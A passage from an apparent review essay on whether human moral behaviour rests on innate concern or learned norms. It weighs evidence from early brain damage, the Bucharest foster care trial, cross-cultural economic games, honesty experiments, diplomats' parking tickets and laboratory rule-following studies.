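Evidence on treatment could help here, but there is little of it. Viding and McCrory call for research into what works for these children and their parents. It is also unclear whether children who improve come to respond more to others' distress or find some other way to behave well. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* describes a trial in which adolescents in foster care took six weeks of compassion training. Afterwards, they rated themselves no less callous than those still waiting for the course. However, the training was short, and the trial did not specifically recruit people with psychopathy.

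### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

In 1948, Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton described a man, now known as J.P., who had grown up with hardly any tissue in his right frontal lobe and damage to the left. At two or three years old, he wandered more than a mile from home without fear of being lost, and neither scolding nor whipping stopped him. He had about average intelligence and exaggeratedly polite manners. He stole cars for joyrides, blamed others for what he did and never kept a job for more than a few months.

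In 1999, neurologists in Iowa described a woman and a man who had both suffered early brain damage. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the man's brain when he was three months old. Both came from stable middle-class homes, and their brothers and sisters behaved normally, but both stole, lied and attacked people without showing guilt. The woman had a baby at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The man also had a child and did nothing to support it.

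People who suffer comparable damage as adults also make bad decisions and behave inappropriately, but in the neurologists' experience of more than 25 such patients, they seldom steal or attack anyone, and the harm they do is mostly to themselves. They still know the rules and can work out how to handle a social problem described to them in the laboratory. The two patients with early damage could not do this, and they reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, at a level typical of ten-year-olds.

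People seem to need this part of the brain to acquire norms, but much less to remember them. The patients with early damage didn't learn from punishment, and a child who can't learn from punishment and reward will have trouble taking on norms even in a good home. This fits theories, such as those of Heyes and Byrnes, in which norms build on a more basic reward system. But the evidence comes from only two people, and neither was a typical psychopath. Their aggression was impulsive, and their lies were easy to see through.

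The Iowa group later looked for more cases. *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) examined all seven people in the group's hospital registry whose damage was mainly confined to this area and occurred before about age five. Six had severe social problems, and none of the three adults could live independently. Seven people with childhood damage elsewhere in the brain did not show the same pattern of poor social behaviour and normal intelligence.

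This is better evidence, but still weak. Two of the seven match the 1999 patients in age and injury, so the studies almost certainly overlap. The psychologist who rated the patients knew them and knew the purpose of the study. One of the six also had low intelligence, which may explain some of her difficulties. The seventh, a nine-year-old girl, got on well at school and was only occasionally aggressive towards her siblings. She was the oldest when the damage occurred, at just over five. That fits the idea that early damage is worse, though one case isn't enough to establish it.

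Early damage may also affect more than the injured area. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that distant parts of the brain need normal contact with the prefrontal cortex to develop properly. If so, we can't learn from these patients where in the brain norms or concern for others reside. Such injuries also don't always lead to crime, as *Neurobiological Correlates in Forensic Assessment* mentions people who have the same injuries as offenders but do not offend.

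### Children who grew up in institutions

The patients with early brain damage had abnormal brains but good homes. Children who spend their first years in an institution are closer to the opposite case. Each carer typically looks after many children, shifts change often, and staff show the children little emotion.

The best evidence on what such care does comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in Romania in 2001. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers chose 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, excluding those with genetic syndromes or signs of harm from alcohol before birth. They drew names from a hat to decide which half would move to foster families, whom they had found and trained. The other half stayed in the institutions, although many left later.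 A further 72 children who had always lived with their own families served as a comparison.

Because the children were assigned by a draw, genes and temperament should have been about the same in both groups. Without the draw, foster parents might have picked the friendliest children. Any later difference beyond chance should therefore come from the care the children received.

*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) reports a follow-up of 95 of the 136 children when they were nearly 13. Children who had begun life in an institution had more callous-unemotional traits than those who had not. Among boys, the traits were significantly weaker in those assigned to foster care. The researchers compared the children by their original assignment, regardless of where they lived later, which tends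 to understate the benefit.

The result is less solid than the design. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports no significant difference between the two groups' average scores when boys and girls were combined. Children left in institutions were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off for high callousness, but with only 95 children in the study, that ratio must be based on few cases. The scores also came from caregivers, who knew where the child had lived.

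The boys seemed to benefit from having a caregiver who responded when they were upset. Caregivers' responsiveness to distress when the boys were three and a half statistically explained the benefit of foster care, but general warmth did not. *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous-unemotional traits* suggests this may be because children whose own distress gets a sensitive response become better at responding to other people's. However, the researchers assigned homes at random but did not control how responsive the caregivers were, so the link may have another explanation. Boys who showed their feelings more may have both received more comfort and seemed less callous.

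Neglect had other effects that could make children harder to get on with. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that, at 16, children assigned to foster care were less irritable than those who were not. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* links early deprivation to poorer learning of associations at about age 12 and, through that, to social problems. So neglect may make children less considerate partly by making it harder for them to learn which actions please people, much as J.P. did not learn from his father's punishments.

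Most toddlers in institutional care still help with simple tasks. Kochukhova, Dyagileva and colleagues (2021), in *Better Language — Faster Helper*, tested 49 toddlers from an institution in Crimea and 49 of the same age and sex who lived with their families. An experimenter dropped a teaspoon into a box where only the child could easily reach it. Thirty-nine of the institutionalised children gave it back, compared with 47 of the others, and the helpers in both groups were about equally quick. The difference was associated with the institutionalised children's weaker language skills, not with living in an institution as such. The children were not randomly assigned to institutional or family care, and some had spent only weeks in the institution. Still, toddlers evidently don't need a devoted parent's encouragement to hand back a dropped object, which counts in favour of an unlearned readiness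 to help, or at least to join in.

### Does an innate drive need a normal upbringing?

The Bucharest results and the twin studies, in which the family environment hardly matters by the age of seven, may differ because nearly all twins in such studies live in ordinary homes, where somebody usually comes when they cry. Differences between ordinary homes may matter little even if growing up without any such care does serious harm, just as differences between adequate diets have little effect on height but famine stunts growth. *Childhood environmental adversity is not linked to lower levels of cooperative behaviour* fits this explanation, since the hardships it measured were much milder than life in a Romanian institution.

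If concern for others is innate, it probably still depends on being cared for. That would not make it a learned norm, because comforting a baby doesn't teach him a rule. The evidence from callous twins also suggests that ordinary care isn't enough for every child to develop concern, and the evidence from patients with early brain damage suggests that it isn't enough for every child to learn norms.

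This evidence is limited because none of these conditions removes only an innate drive. Psychopathy and prefrontal damage both affect learning from punishment, and institutions deprive children of conversation and play as well as comfort. The Bucharest boys may have had an innate concern for others that faded without care, or they may have had no such drive and missed the chance to learn concern from someone who showed it to them. A questionnaire about callousness at 12 can't distinguish these possibilities. Measuring how a child's body reacts to another person's distress, as Hepach and colleagues did with toddlers' pupils, would come closer, particularly if researchers did it soon after the child moved to a foster family and again some years later.

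## Comparisons between societies

Twin studies can't detect the effect of what every family in a population teaches its children, so researchers have to compare populations. But people in two countries can behave differently because of their values or because of their incentives. A clerk who takes bribes may see nothing wrong with it, or he may know that honest clerks lose their jobs. The most useful comparisons therefore put people from different societies in the same situation, with the same rewards and risk of being caught.

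### Ultimatum and dictator games in small-scale societies

Until the late 1990s, economists had run economic games mostly with university students, who behaved much alike in cities as far apart as Pittsburgh and Tokyo. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd et al., 2005) describes how field researchers ran the games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. They mainly used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer as little as possible.

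No society fitted that prediction fully, but the societies differed from one another far more than groups of students do. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although nearly half were for 30% or less. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, rejected about a quarter of theirs.

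An ultimatum offer can reflect generosity or fear of rejection. One comparison in Ecuador comes close to separating these motives. The Achuar and the Quichua of Conambo are neighbours and often intermarry. The researcher paired players from the two groups at random, so proposers from both faced the same risk of rejection. Achuar proposers offered 43% of the stake on average, and Quichua proposers offered 25%. The two groups may still have expected different reactions, and each had only about 15 proposers.

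Players often seemed to treat a game as something familiar. The Orma of Kenya called the public goods game "the harambee game", after their custom of collecting money for a school or a road. Wealthier Orma are expected to give more to a harambee, and they also gave more in the game. In the ultimatum game, which didn't remind them of the custom, wealth made no difference. In New Guinea, where a large gift puts the recipient in debt, some Au and Gnau players rejected offers of more than half the money.

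The Hadza show how much sharing can depend on social control. They share meat widely, but many look for ways to avoid it, and hunters sometimes wait outside camp until dark to bring meat home unseen. Henrich and colleagues attribute much of the sharing to fear of gossip and ostracism. In the anonymous dictator game, Hadza players gave only 20% of the stake on average, but few gave nothing, although giving nothing is the most common choice among students.

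The researchers also ranked the societies by how much people depended on cooperation outside the family and by how involved they were in markets and larger communities. These two rankings accounted for 47% of the variation in average ultimatum offers. The rankings were partly subjective, since the field researchers produced several of them by standing in a line and swapping places until they agreed on the order. Within societies, a person's sex, age, wealth and schooling explained little of the variation. This suggests that players followed their group's norms more than they responded to their personal circumstances.

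### Markets, religion and the size of communities

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reports a second round of games in 15 populations, ten of them new. This time every population played the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot reject the offer. Average offers still ranged from 26% to 47%, so the differences don't come only from fear of rejection.

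The researchers measured market involvement as the share of its calories that a household bought rather than grew, hunted or caught. For each additional 20 percentage points in this share, people gave about 3.4 percentage points more in the dictator game. Followers of Islam or Christianity gave about 6 points more than other people, but this result is much less secure. It disappeared when the researchers controlled for differences between continents, because the few participants who followed a local religion or no religion were concentrated in a few places.

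A likely reason for the link with markets is that trade with strangers works better where people expect fair treatment from someone they will never meet again. But the study can't show which came first, because communities that already treated strangers fairly may have found it easier to trade. And its two New Guinea populations made fairly high offers despite buying little of their food.

Playing anonymously for cash may bring market norms to mind, so a low offer from a villager who rarely uses money is weak evidence about how he treats his neighbours. Some players may also have doubted that their choices were secret, but additional checks suggested this didn't explain the main results.

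Larger communities punished low offers more. Holding other factors constant, the model predicts that the most common choice in a community of 50 people is to accept any offer, whereas in one of 5,000 it is to reject anything below half. People in a small community can rely on reputation to discourage selfishness, which is harder where many residents don't know one another. The link between markets and offers did not change when the researchers controlled for each population's willingness to punish. Henrich interprets this as a sign that people had internalised a norm of fairness. This is reasonable, though players could also have been thinking about what others would approve of.

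### Students in sixteen cities

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared 16 cities using participants who were as similar as possible. In total, 1,120 undergraduates played ten rounds of the public goods game in anonymous groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed to the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. In one version, players could also spend a token to take three tokens away from another member.

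| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat were slightly more cooperative than students in Boston. With punishment, the Boston students' contributions nearly doubled, while the Muscat students' contributions stayed the same. The results without punishment give no reason to believe that Omani students cared less about the group, though someone who had seen only the results with punishment might have concluded that they did.

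The difference came mainly from whom people punished. Students in all the cities punished those who contributed less than they did, and there was only weak evidence that this punishment differed between cities. But in some cities, including Muscat and Athens, students also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Revenge is probably part of the reason, since people who had lost tokens to punishment in one round often punished generous players in the next. A student in such a group has less reason to contribute, because contributing may not protect her from punishment.

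Every group had the same formal rules, but each player's real incentives depended on the other players' norms. This makes it harder to tell whether societies differ in values or in incentives.

People punished generous players more often in countries with weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The study covered only 16 cities, so these correlations are easy to over-interpret. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that the economist Herbert Gintis linked low levels of this punishment to democracy, but notes that China is a clear exception.

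### The age at which local norms appear

If adults differ because they have learned different norms, young children in different societies should be more alike than their parents. In *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (2013), Bailey House and colleagues tested 326 children aged 3 to 14, and 120 adults, in six societies that included foragers, herders and city dwellers. When sharing meant giving something up, children everywhere shared less as they approached middle childhood, at about six. After that the societies diverged, and children became more like the adults around them. When sharing required no sacrifice, it increased steadily with age and differed little between societies.

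House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, studied norms more directly in eight societies. People's judgements of the right choice predicted how adults in their society behaved. Children's responsiveness to a new norm developed similarly in every society, and differences in sharing between societies appeared in middle childhood as this responsiveness grew. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) found a similar pattern among 603 participants from six societies, who began to punish selfishness towards someone else in middle childhood.

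Children everywhere therefore seem to become ready to adopt norms at about the same age, though the norms differ between societies. This readiness may be innate, but the pattern also fits Heyes's view that children acquire it through conversation, since children in all these societies grow up hearing talk about what people should do. Some of the change may also come from concern for reputation, which becomes more sophisticated at the same age.

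In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Peter Blake and colleagues let one child in each pair accept or reject a division of sweets. If the child rejected it, neither child got any. In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that gave them less than their partner. Older children also rejected divisions that gave them more, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda. Resentment at getting less is therefore more likely to be universal than reluctance to get more, which probably depends more on local norms.

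*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a study of three- and five-year-olds in seven cultures. In four of them, the most common response was to keep all the food. Sharing with people one knows may develop differently. Hadza adults gave little to anonymous strangers, but Crittenden and Zes (2015), in *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, found that Hadza children shared more food as they got older, mostly with children who also shared with them.

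### Dice and lost wallets

In *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies* (2016), Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz tested honesty where nobody could catch a liar. About 2,500 young people in 23 countries rolled a die twice in private and reported the first roll. They received as many units of money as the number they reported, except that a six earned nothing. The average payment would be 2.5 units if everyone was honest, about 3.5 if everyone reported the better of their two rolls, and 5 if everyone reported a five.

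People claimed about 3.2 units on average in countries with little corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, and about 3.5 in countries with more. The average did not come close to 5 in any country. The researchers had measured this rule-breaking in 2003, when the participants were too young to have contributed to it, so their own dishonesty is unlikely to have caused the corruption. They may have grown up with a norm that tolerated small lies, or they may have believed that everyone else would lie.

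Most participants seem to have either told the truth or stretched it in ways they could excuse. Someone who reports the better of two real rolls can still think of herself as fairly honest. This suggests that people in all these countries care about honesty to some extent, and that societies differ more in which excuses they accept.

The lost wallets mentioned at the beginning come from *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), by Alain Cohn and colleagues. Research assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets to employees at hotels, banks, museums, post offices and other institutions in 40 countries, saying they had found them outside. Each wallet was a transparent case containing business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13.

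The share of employees who emailed the owner of a lost wallet ranged from about one in seven in China to about three in four in Switzerland. Overall, 40% did so when the wallet held no money and 51% when it did. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries, although economists and members of the public had predicted the opposite. In the three countries where some wallets held about $94, the rate rose further with the larger sum. Employees were also more likely to write if the wallet contained a key, which was useful only to its owner. So they seem to have cared about the owner, and they probably also disliked feeling like thieves, a feeling that grows with the amount of money.

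The ranking of countries is less reliable. An employee can keep a wallet safe for its owner without sending an email, and people differ in how much they use email at work. In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* (2023), Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China and checked what happened to the wallets. Employees sent emails about as rarely as in the original study, but most of the wallets were still there to be collected. The original ranking therefore measured a custom about contacting strangers as if it were honesty. This criticism weakens the comparison between wallets with and without money much less, because both kinds went to similar employees in the same country.

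### United Nations diplomats and their parking tickets

*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses a natural experiment in New York to study values and incentives. It covers officials from 149 countries who worked at missions to the United Nations, most of them within a mile of its headquarters. Police could ticket their cars, but until late 2002 diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make them pay. They accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in about five years. The most common offence was stopping in a no-standing loading zone, typically in front of someone else's driveway or business entrance.

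Some countries' diplomatic missions had hundreds of unpaid parking tickets a year and others had none, although diplomats from every country could avoid paying the fines. This suggests that avoiding fines is not the only reason people obey parking rules.

| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, November 1997 to November 2002 | The same, November 2002 to November 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
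| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Diplomats from countries with more corruption tended to have more unpaid tickets. After adjusting for the size of the mission, a drop in corruption from Nigeria's level to Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer unpaid tickets. But corruption at home only roughly predicts how many unpaid tickets an individual mission has. Colombia and Ecuador had none despite fairly high corruption, and Kuwait had the most although its corruption was below average.

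All these diplomats lived in the same city under the same immunity, so differences in New York's enforcement can't explain the pattern. Wealth doesn't explain it either, because the link with corruption remained when Fisman and Miguel compared countries with similar incomes. This makes it unlikely that the pattern arose because rich missions rented more parking spaces. The link also held for tickets issued late at night and far from the United Nations, and for parking in front of fire hydrants, so it wasn't limited to busy days at work or trivial offences.

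The diplomats had therefore brought something from home, perhaps an internalised norm or perhaps fear of what people there would think or do. Fisman and Miguel looked for signs of such fear and found few. A search of 504 European news outlets produced only 25 stories about diplomats' parking tickets, and hardly any were about a country's own diplomats. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting did not leave sooner. A former city commissioner recalled that missions rarely punished their staff for parking offences. None of this rules out an ambassador's private disapproval, and Fisman and Miguel accept that the tickets may measure what a country tolerates more than what its diplomats value.

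The longer diplomats stayed in New York, the more tickets they left unpaid. The article reports a rise of 8.4% a month, but its model uses the logarithm of months, which implies a rise of only about 6% each time a diplomat's stay doubles. The proportional rise was greatest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, though they started from a very low level and the difference was not significant in one stricter analysis. Diplomats' norms may have weakened because breaking the rules had no consequences, as in Gavrilets's model, in which a person's standards drift towards her own behaviour. Alternatively, they may have needed time to discover that nobody would make them pay.

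In the autumn of 2002, the city gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid tickets. Unpaid tickets then fell by about 98%. Some diplomats may have kept parking illegally and started paying, but total tickets, including paid ones, still fell by well over 90%. Few diplomats can have changed their values within weeks, so the drop is strong evidence that most of the earlier violations depended on the lack of enforcement.

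After enforcement began, diplomats from more corrupt countries still tended to get more tickets, but so few that it hardly mattered to New York. Home norms had made a great difference when illegal parking went unpunished, and made much less once diplomats could lose their plates for it. The city didn't withdraw enforcement during the study, so Fisman and Miguel could not test whether three years of obeying the rules had created a norm that would last without it.

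Diplomats are an unusual group, and some countries may have sent more law-abiding officials than others. Officials' feelings about the host country may also have influenced their behaviour. Fisman and Miguel's *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the study, reported more violations by officials from countries where people had a less favourable view of the United States. The published article gives this finding little weight because it did not hold up in the main type of analysis.

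### Compatriots, family and friends

Most of these studies concern strangers, and societies may differ mainly in how people treat strangers. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), Angelo Romano and colleagues had more than 18,000 people play a cooperation game with partners from their own country or another. People favoured their compatriots to a similar degree across the countries, whether their choices were private or public, so concern for reputation can't easily explain the preference. But people everywhere could have learned it, because every country teaches its citizens that they belong together.

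People in different societies also seem to behave more alike when they know each other and the favour is small. For *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (2023), Giovanni Rossi and colleagues filmed daily life among family, friends and neighbours in eight cultures on five continents. People asked for small favours, such as passing a utensil, every couple of minutes on average. They granted these requests about seven times as often as they refused them, and usually gave a reason when they refused.

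The recordings can't distinguish an innate readiness to help from help given because people know the recipient will soon be helping them in return. But they show that it is risky to treat low offers in an anonymous game as a sign that people in some societies are less helpful in general.

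## Laboratory experiments that remove outside reasons to behave well

A hotel clerk who emails the owner of a lost wallet may want to help him, or may worry that the person who handed it in will come back to check. Field researchers can't remove that worry to see whether the clerk would still send the email. Laboratory researchers can come closer by removing the audience, the punishment or the victim and measuring how much good behaviour remains.

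### Giving when nobody can find out

In most dictator games, the players never learn each other's names, but the experimenter knows how much each player gave. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues suspected that players gave money partly so that the experimenter wouldn't think them greedy. For *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (working paper 1991, published 1994), they designed a version in which the experimenter couldn't know how much each player gave.

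In each session, fourteen students received plain envelopes. Twelve held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held twenty blank slips. Each student opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, took out ten pieces of paper in any mixture, and left the other ten for a stranger in another room, so all the envelopes felt equally thick afterwards. Another student, not a researcher, recorded without names what the strangers received.

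Of the 36 students who had money to divide, about two thirds gave nothing and 84% gave a dollar or less. Two gave $5, and one gave $9. In an earlier version by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, the experimenter could see the choices, and only about a fifth gave nothing.

Besides hiding the choice from the experimenter, the envelopes gave selfish students an excuse, because a stranger who found only blank paper couldn't tell whether the giver had kept the money or had never had any. The elaborate secrecy may also have suggested to students that they were expected to keep the money. In *Dictator Game Giving* (1998), Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Rami Zwick compared giving with and without anonymity towards the experimenter and found no reliable difference. Anonymity probably matters, but less consistently than the first result suggests.

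How people came by the money also matters. In other sessions, Hoffman and colleagues found that students gave less if they had earned the role of dictator by doing well in a quiz. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, noted that people in the earlier anonymous games had still shared in about 40% of cases. When Cherry and colleagues combined full anonymity with money that the dictators had earned, more than nine in ten gave nothing.

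This is strong evidence against a general urge to share with anyone, but weak evidence against other innate or internalised motives. The recipient was not crying, hungry or in danger, so the experiment did not test a drive to relieve distress. It also did little to test internalised norms, because few parents teach their children to give part of their wages to an unnamed student.

### Taking money and avoiding the facts

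In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), the economist John List found that far fewer people give money when they could also take it. Both players began with $5, and the dictator had another $5 to divide. When dictators could only give, 71% gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 35% gave, and when they could take up to $5, 10% did. If Anna gives Ben $1 because she likes that division best, the option to take $1 from him shouldn't change her choice, because she has already turned down the chance to keep everything.

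Nicholas Bardsley reported similar results in *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* (2008). He argued that players look for clues about an experiment's purpose, and that someone given money and the option to give it away will guess that giving is the point. Adding an option to take $5 also makes giving nothing look almost decent, when in the ordinary game it is the meanest thing a player can do. Under either explanation, the usual gift in a dictator game is a poor measure of how much one person cares about another.

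List also ran a version in which both players had worked for their money. About two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took any, although they could have taken a stranger's earnings without punishment. In the laboratory, people seem to follow a norm against taking what someone else has earned more reliably than they act generously.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang let people avoid knowing whether they were doing harm (*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, 2007). In their basic version, a player could choose $6 for himself and $1 for the other player, or $5 for each of them. About three quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, the player still earned $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but didn't know which was better for the other player. He could find out for free by clicking a button, but nearly half of the players never did. When the hidden amounts matched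 those in the basic version, only 38% chose the equal split.

That figure comes from just 16 people, but later studies support it. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and colleagues, pooled 22 articles and found that 40% of participants avoided free information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when they were given the information.

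People who wanted the other player to do well would have clicked to see the information, and people who didn't care at all would have had no reason to avoid it, since they could have taken the $6 openly in the basic version. Those who avoid it seem to feel bound by a norm, or by their opinion of themselves, only once they know that it applies. Byrnes's account of sympathy allows for this, because looking away relieves discomfort, just as helping does.

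### Pictures of eyes

If being watched makes people generous, a picture of eyes might too. In *Nobody's Watching?* (2005), Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler found that many more people gave money in a dictator game when the computer screen showed stylised eyes. Melissa Bateson and colleagues (2006) put pictures above an honesty box for coffee and milk in a university common room. People paid nearly three times as much in weeks when the pictures showed eyes as in weeks when they showed flowers.

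These results offered a simple explanation of why people are kind in private. If people react automatically to signs of an observer, and a drawing can trigger that reaction, then people who give while alone may just be acting as if someone were watching.

The effect on generosity mostly disappeared as evidence accumulated. Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the available experiments in two meta-analyses, one of how much people gave and one of whether they gave at all, and found no effect in either (*Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity*, 2017). Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox (2019) did find that antisocial behaviour such as littering and theft was about a third less common near pictures of eyes. But they had only 15 experiments, and a poster of eyes in a bicycle park may work as a warning that someone really is watching.

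These findings make it unlikely that an automatic reaction to eyes explains much of the good behaviour that remains in private. They don't rule out an effect of real observers, because people know that a drawing can't see them.

### Cooperation with and without punishment

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested the effect of punishment in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game without punishment and ten with it, some groups in the opposite order. In groups that stayed together, about half the players contributed nothing in the last round without punishment, while more than four fifths contributed everything they could in the last round with it.

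Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had been punished, and dropped when it was no longer possible. Judged by whether it outlasted the sanctions, most of this cooperation depended on circumstances. But even in groups that the researchers reshuffled every round, players still paid to punish people who had contributed little, although they gained nothing if those people later contributed more.

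Punishment is also wasteful. *Rules, Cooperation and Punishment* (Roycroft-Sherry, 2025) reviews later experiments and reports that punishment works best when it costs the punisher little and the target a lot. In one experiment, groups that could punish needed about 17 rounds before their total earnings overtook those of groups that could not.

Some people seem to cooperate without the threat of punishment. *Norms Make Preferences Social* (Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov, 2016) first measured how long each participant obeyed a series of red lights when waiting lost them money. It then used the scores to form groups for a public goods game, without telling the players how they had been grouped. According to Roycroft-Sherry, groups of strong rule-followers kept up their contributions for ten rounds with no punishment. Contributions declined as usual in groups of weak rule-followers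 and in mixed groups.

The mixed groups matter because most real groups are mixed. Someone who observed only mixed groups would conclude that nobody in them had a lasting motive to cooperate.

### Do the players understand the game?

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West doubt that public goods games reveal much about kindness. In *Prosocial Preferences Do Not Explain Human Cooperation in Public-Goods Games* (2013), some participants put money into a "black box" that returned an amount according to a formula. These participants didn't know that the returns depended on other people, so they can't have been trying to help anyone. They still contributed about as much as players in the ordinary game, and their contributions also declined over time.

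In a second paper (2016), written with Claire El Mouden, they had people play with computers instead of other people. Many paid in more when the computers did, although no other person could benefit. Many also wrongly believed that the most profitable contribution depended on what the others paid. On this view, contributions decline because players gradually learn how to earn more, not because disappointed cooperators give up.

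Confusion accounts for part of the cooperation in these games. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban (2002), who also compared human and computer partners, put its share at about half, so the other half needs another explanation. Even the contributions to computers may come from habits formed in dealing with other people, though the participants' mistaken beliefs about their earnings suggest that habit isn't the only cause.

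Confusion is also a poor explanation for why the groups of strong rule-followers kept paying. Like the other groups, they had ten rounds to learn that paying nothing was more profitable. The best reply to Burton-Chellew and West, however, comes from tasks that are much harder to misunderstand.

### Lying when nobody can check

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, combined data from 90 experiments similar to Gächter and Schulz's. More than 44,000 people in 47 countries privately rolled a die, tossed a coin or made a similar draw, and their payment depended on the result they reported.

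People gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Suppose that players report their own die roll and receive $1 for a one, $2 for a two, and so on up to $6. They would earn $3.50 on average if they were all honest, and $6 if they always reported a six. The combined results correspond to about $4.10. Larger payments made little difference.

Abeler and his co-authors concluded that people want both to be honest and to appear honest. The second motive helps to explain why some liars report a number just below the highest, which looks less suspicious, even though nobody can prove that they lied. The behaviour of this dishonest minority is therefore some of the clearest evidence that an imagined audience can affect what people do in private.

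### Waiting at a red light for no reason

Lying for money harms someone, even if only the researcher who pays, and most children hear that it is wrong. Neither reason to behave well applied in the experiments by Gächter and colleagues described at the beginning, in which people moved a circle past a traffic light. The rule protected nobody, and participants had learned of it only a minute earlier. If they had internalised anything, it must have been a general norm of following rules.

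The researchers distinguish four motives for following a rule: respect for the rule itself, incentives, a wish to meet social expectations, and concern for the effects on others, which they call "social preferences". Respect for rules is closest to an internalised norm, while incentives are part of present circumstances. Social expectations also depend on circumstances, though the wish to meet them may be learned or innate. Concern for others could come from an innate drive or a norm. Only respect for the rule and social expectations could lead people to wait in the basic experiment.

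The light turned green after 12 seconds, but participants didn't know how long it would take. On top of a fixed fee of $0.50, they typically earned $0.35 if they waited and about $0.85 if they went straight through. Most of the 14,034 participants in the series were Americans recruited online between 2014 and 2018.

Among 4,970 people who only read the instructions, 70.0% waited. Another 2,762 first had to work out what they would earn by waiting and by not waiting, and 57.8% of them waited. So roughly 12 percentage points of the obedience depended on people not thinking about what waiting would cost them. Confusion can't easily explain the rest, because the people in the second group had just calculated that cost.

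As a further check, 420 people did the task alone three times. Among those who answered the questions about earnings, 50% waited the first time, 63% the second and 59% the third. If people had waited by mistake, or because they expected the light to change sooner, fewer should have waited the second and third times. Instead, obedience rose and stayed above its starting level, whereas contributions in public goods games fall with experience.

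Most people still obeyed when Gächter and colleagues replaced the traffic light with a cross above a grey waiting area (59.7% of 1,251), so familiarity with real traffic lights doesn't explain the result either. People who called themselves patient were more likely to wait, so patience plays some part. But 56% of participants across five countries followed the rule in a task by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov that involves no waiting, where the rule is to put balls into the less profitable of two buckets.

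In the supplement to their paper, Gächter and colleagues report a very different result from an online run in 2021, in which only 25% of participants followed the rule. They discount this result because 60% of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Only 40 people in the traffic light task had neither problem. Their explanation is more plausible because a much larger later study, described below, replicated the original finding.

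### How much depends on other people

In the second set of experiments by Gächter and colleagues, participants chose in advance whether to wait in each of five cases, which differed in how much other people obeyed or disapproved. One case matched the real figures from an earlier study and determined participants' earnings, so they had a reason to answer truthfully.

The share of participants who chose to follow the rule rose from 28.5% when at most a fifth of other people followed it to 56% when more than four fifths did. Other people's disapproval of breaking the rule had a slightly smaller effect, raising the share from 35% to 56%. About a fifth of participants always followed the rule, about three in ten never did, and another three in ten began to follow it once enough others did or disapproved of breaking it. The rest showed no consistent pattern.

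Seeing what others do may influence people more than imagining it, so the third set of experiments showed participants what others had done. Each person did the task alone, then alongside one to six circles that replayed the movements of earlier participants, and then alone again. More than 7,000 people took part, across 27 versions with different mixtures of obedient and disobedient earlier participants.

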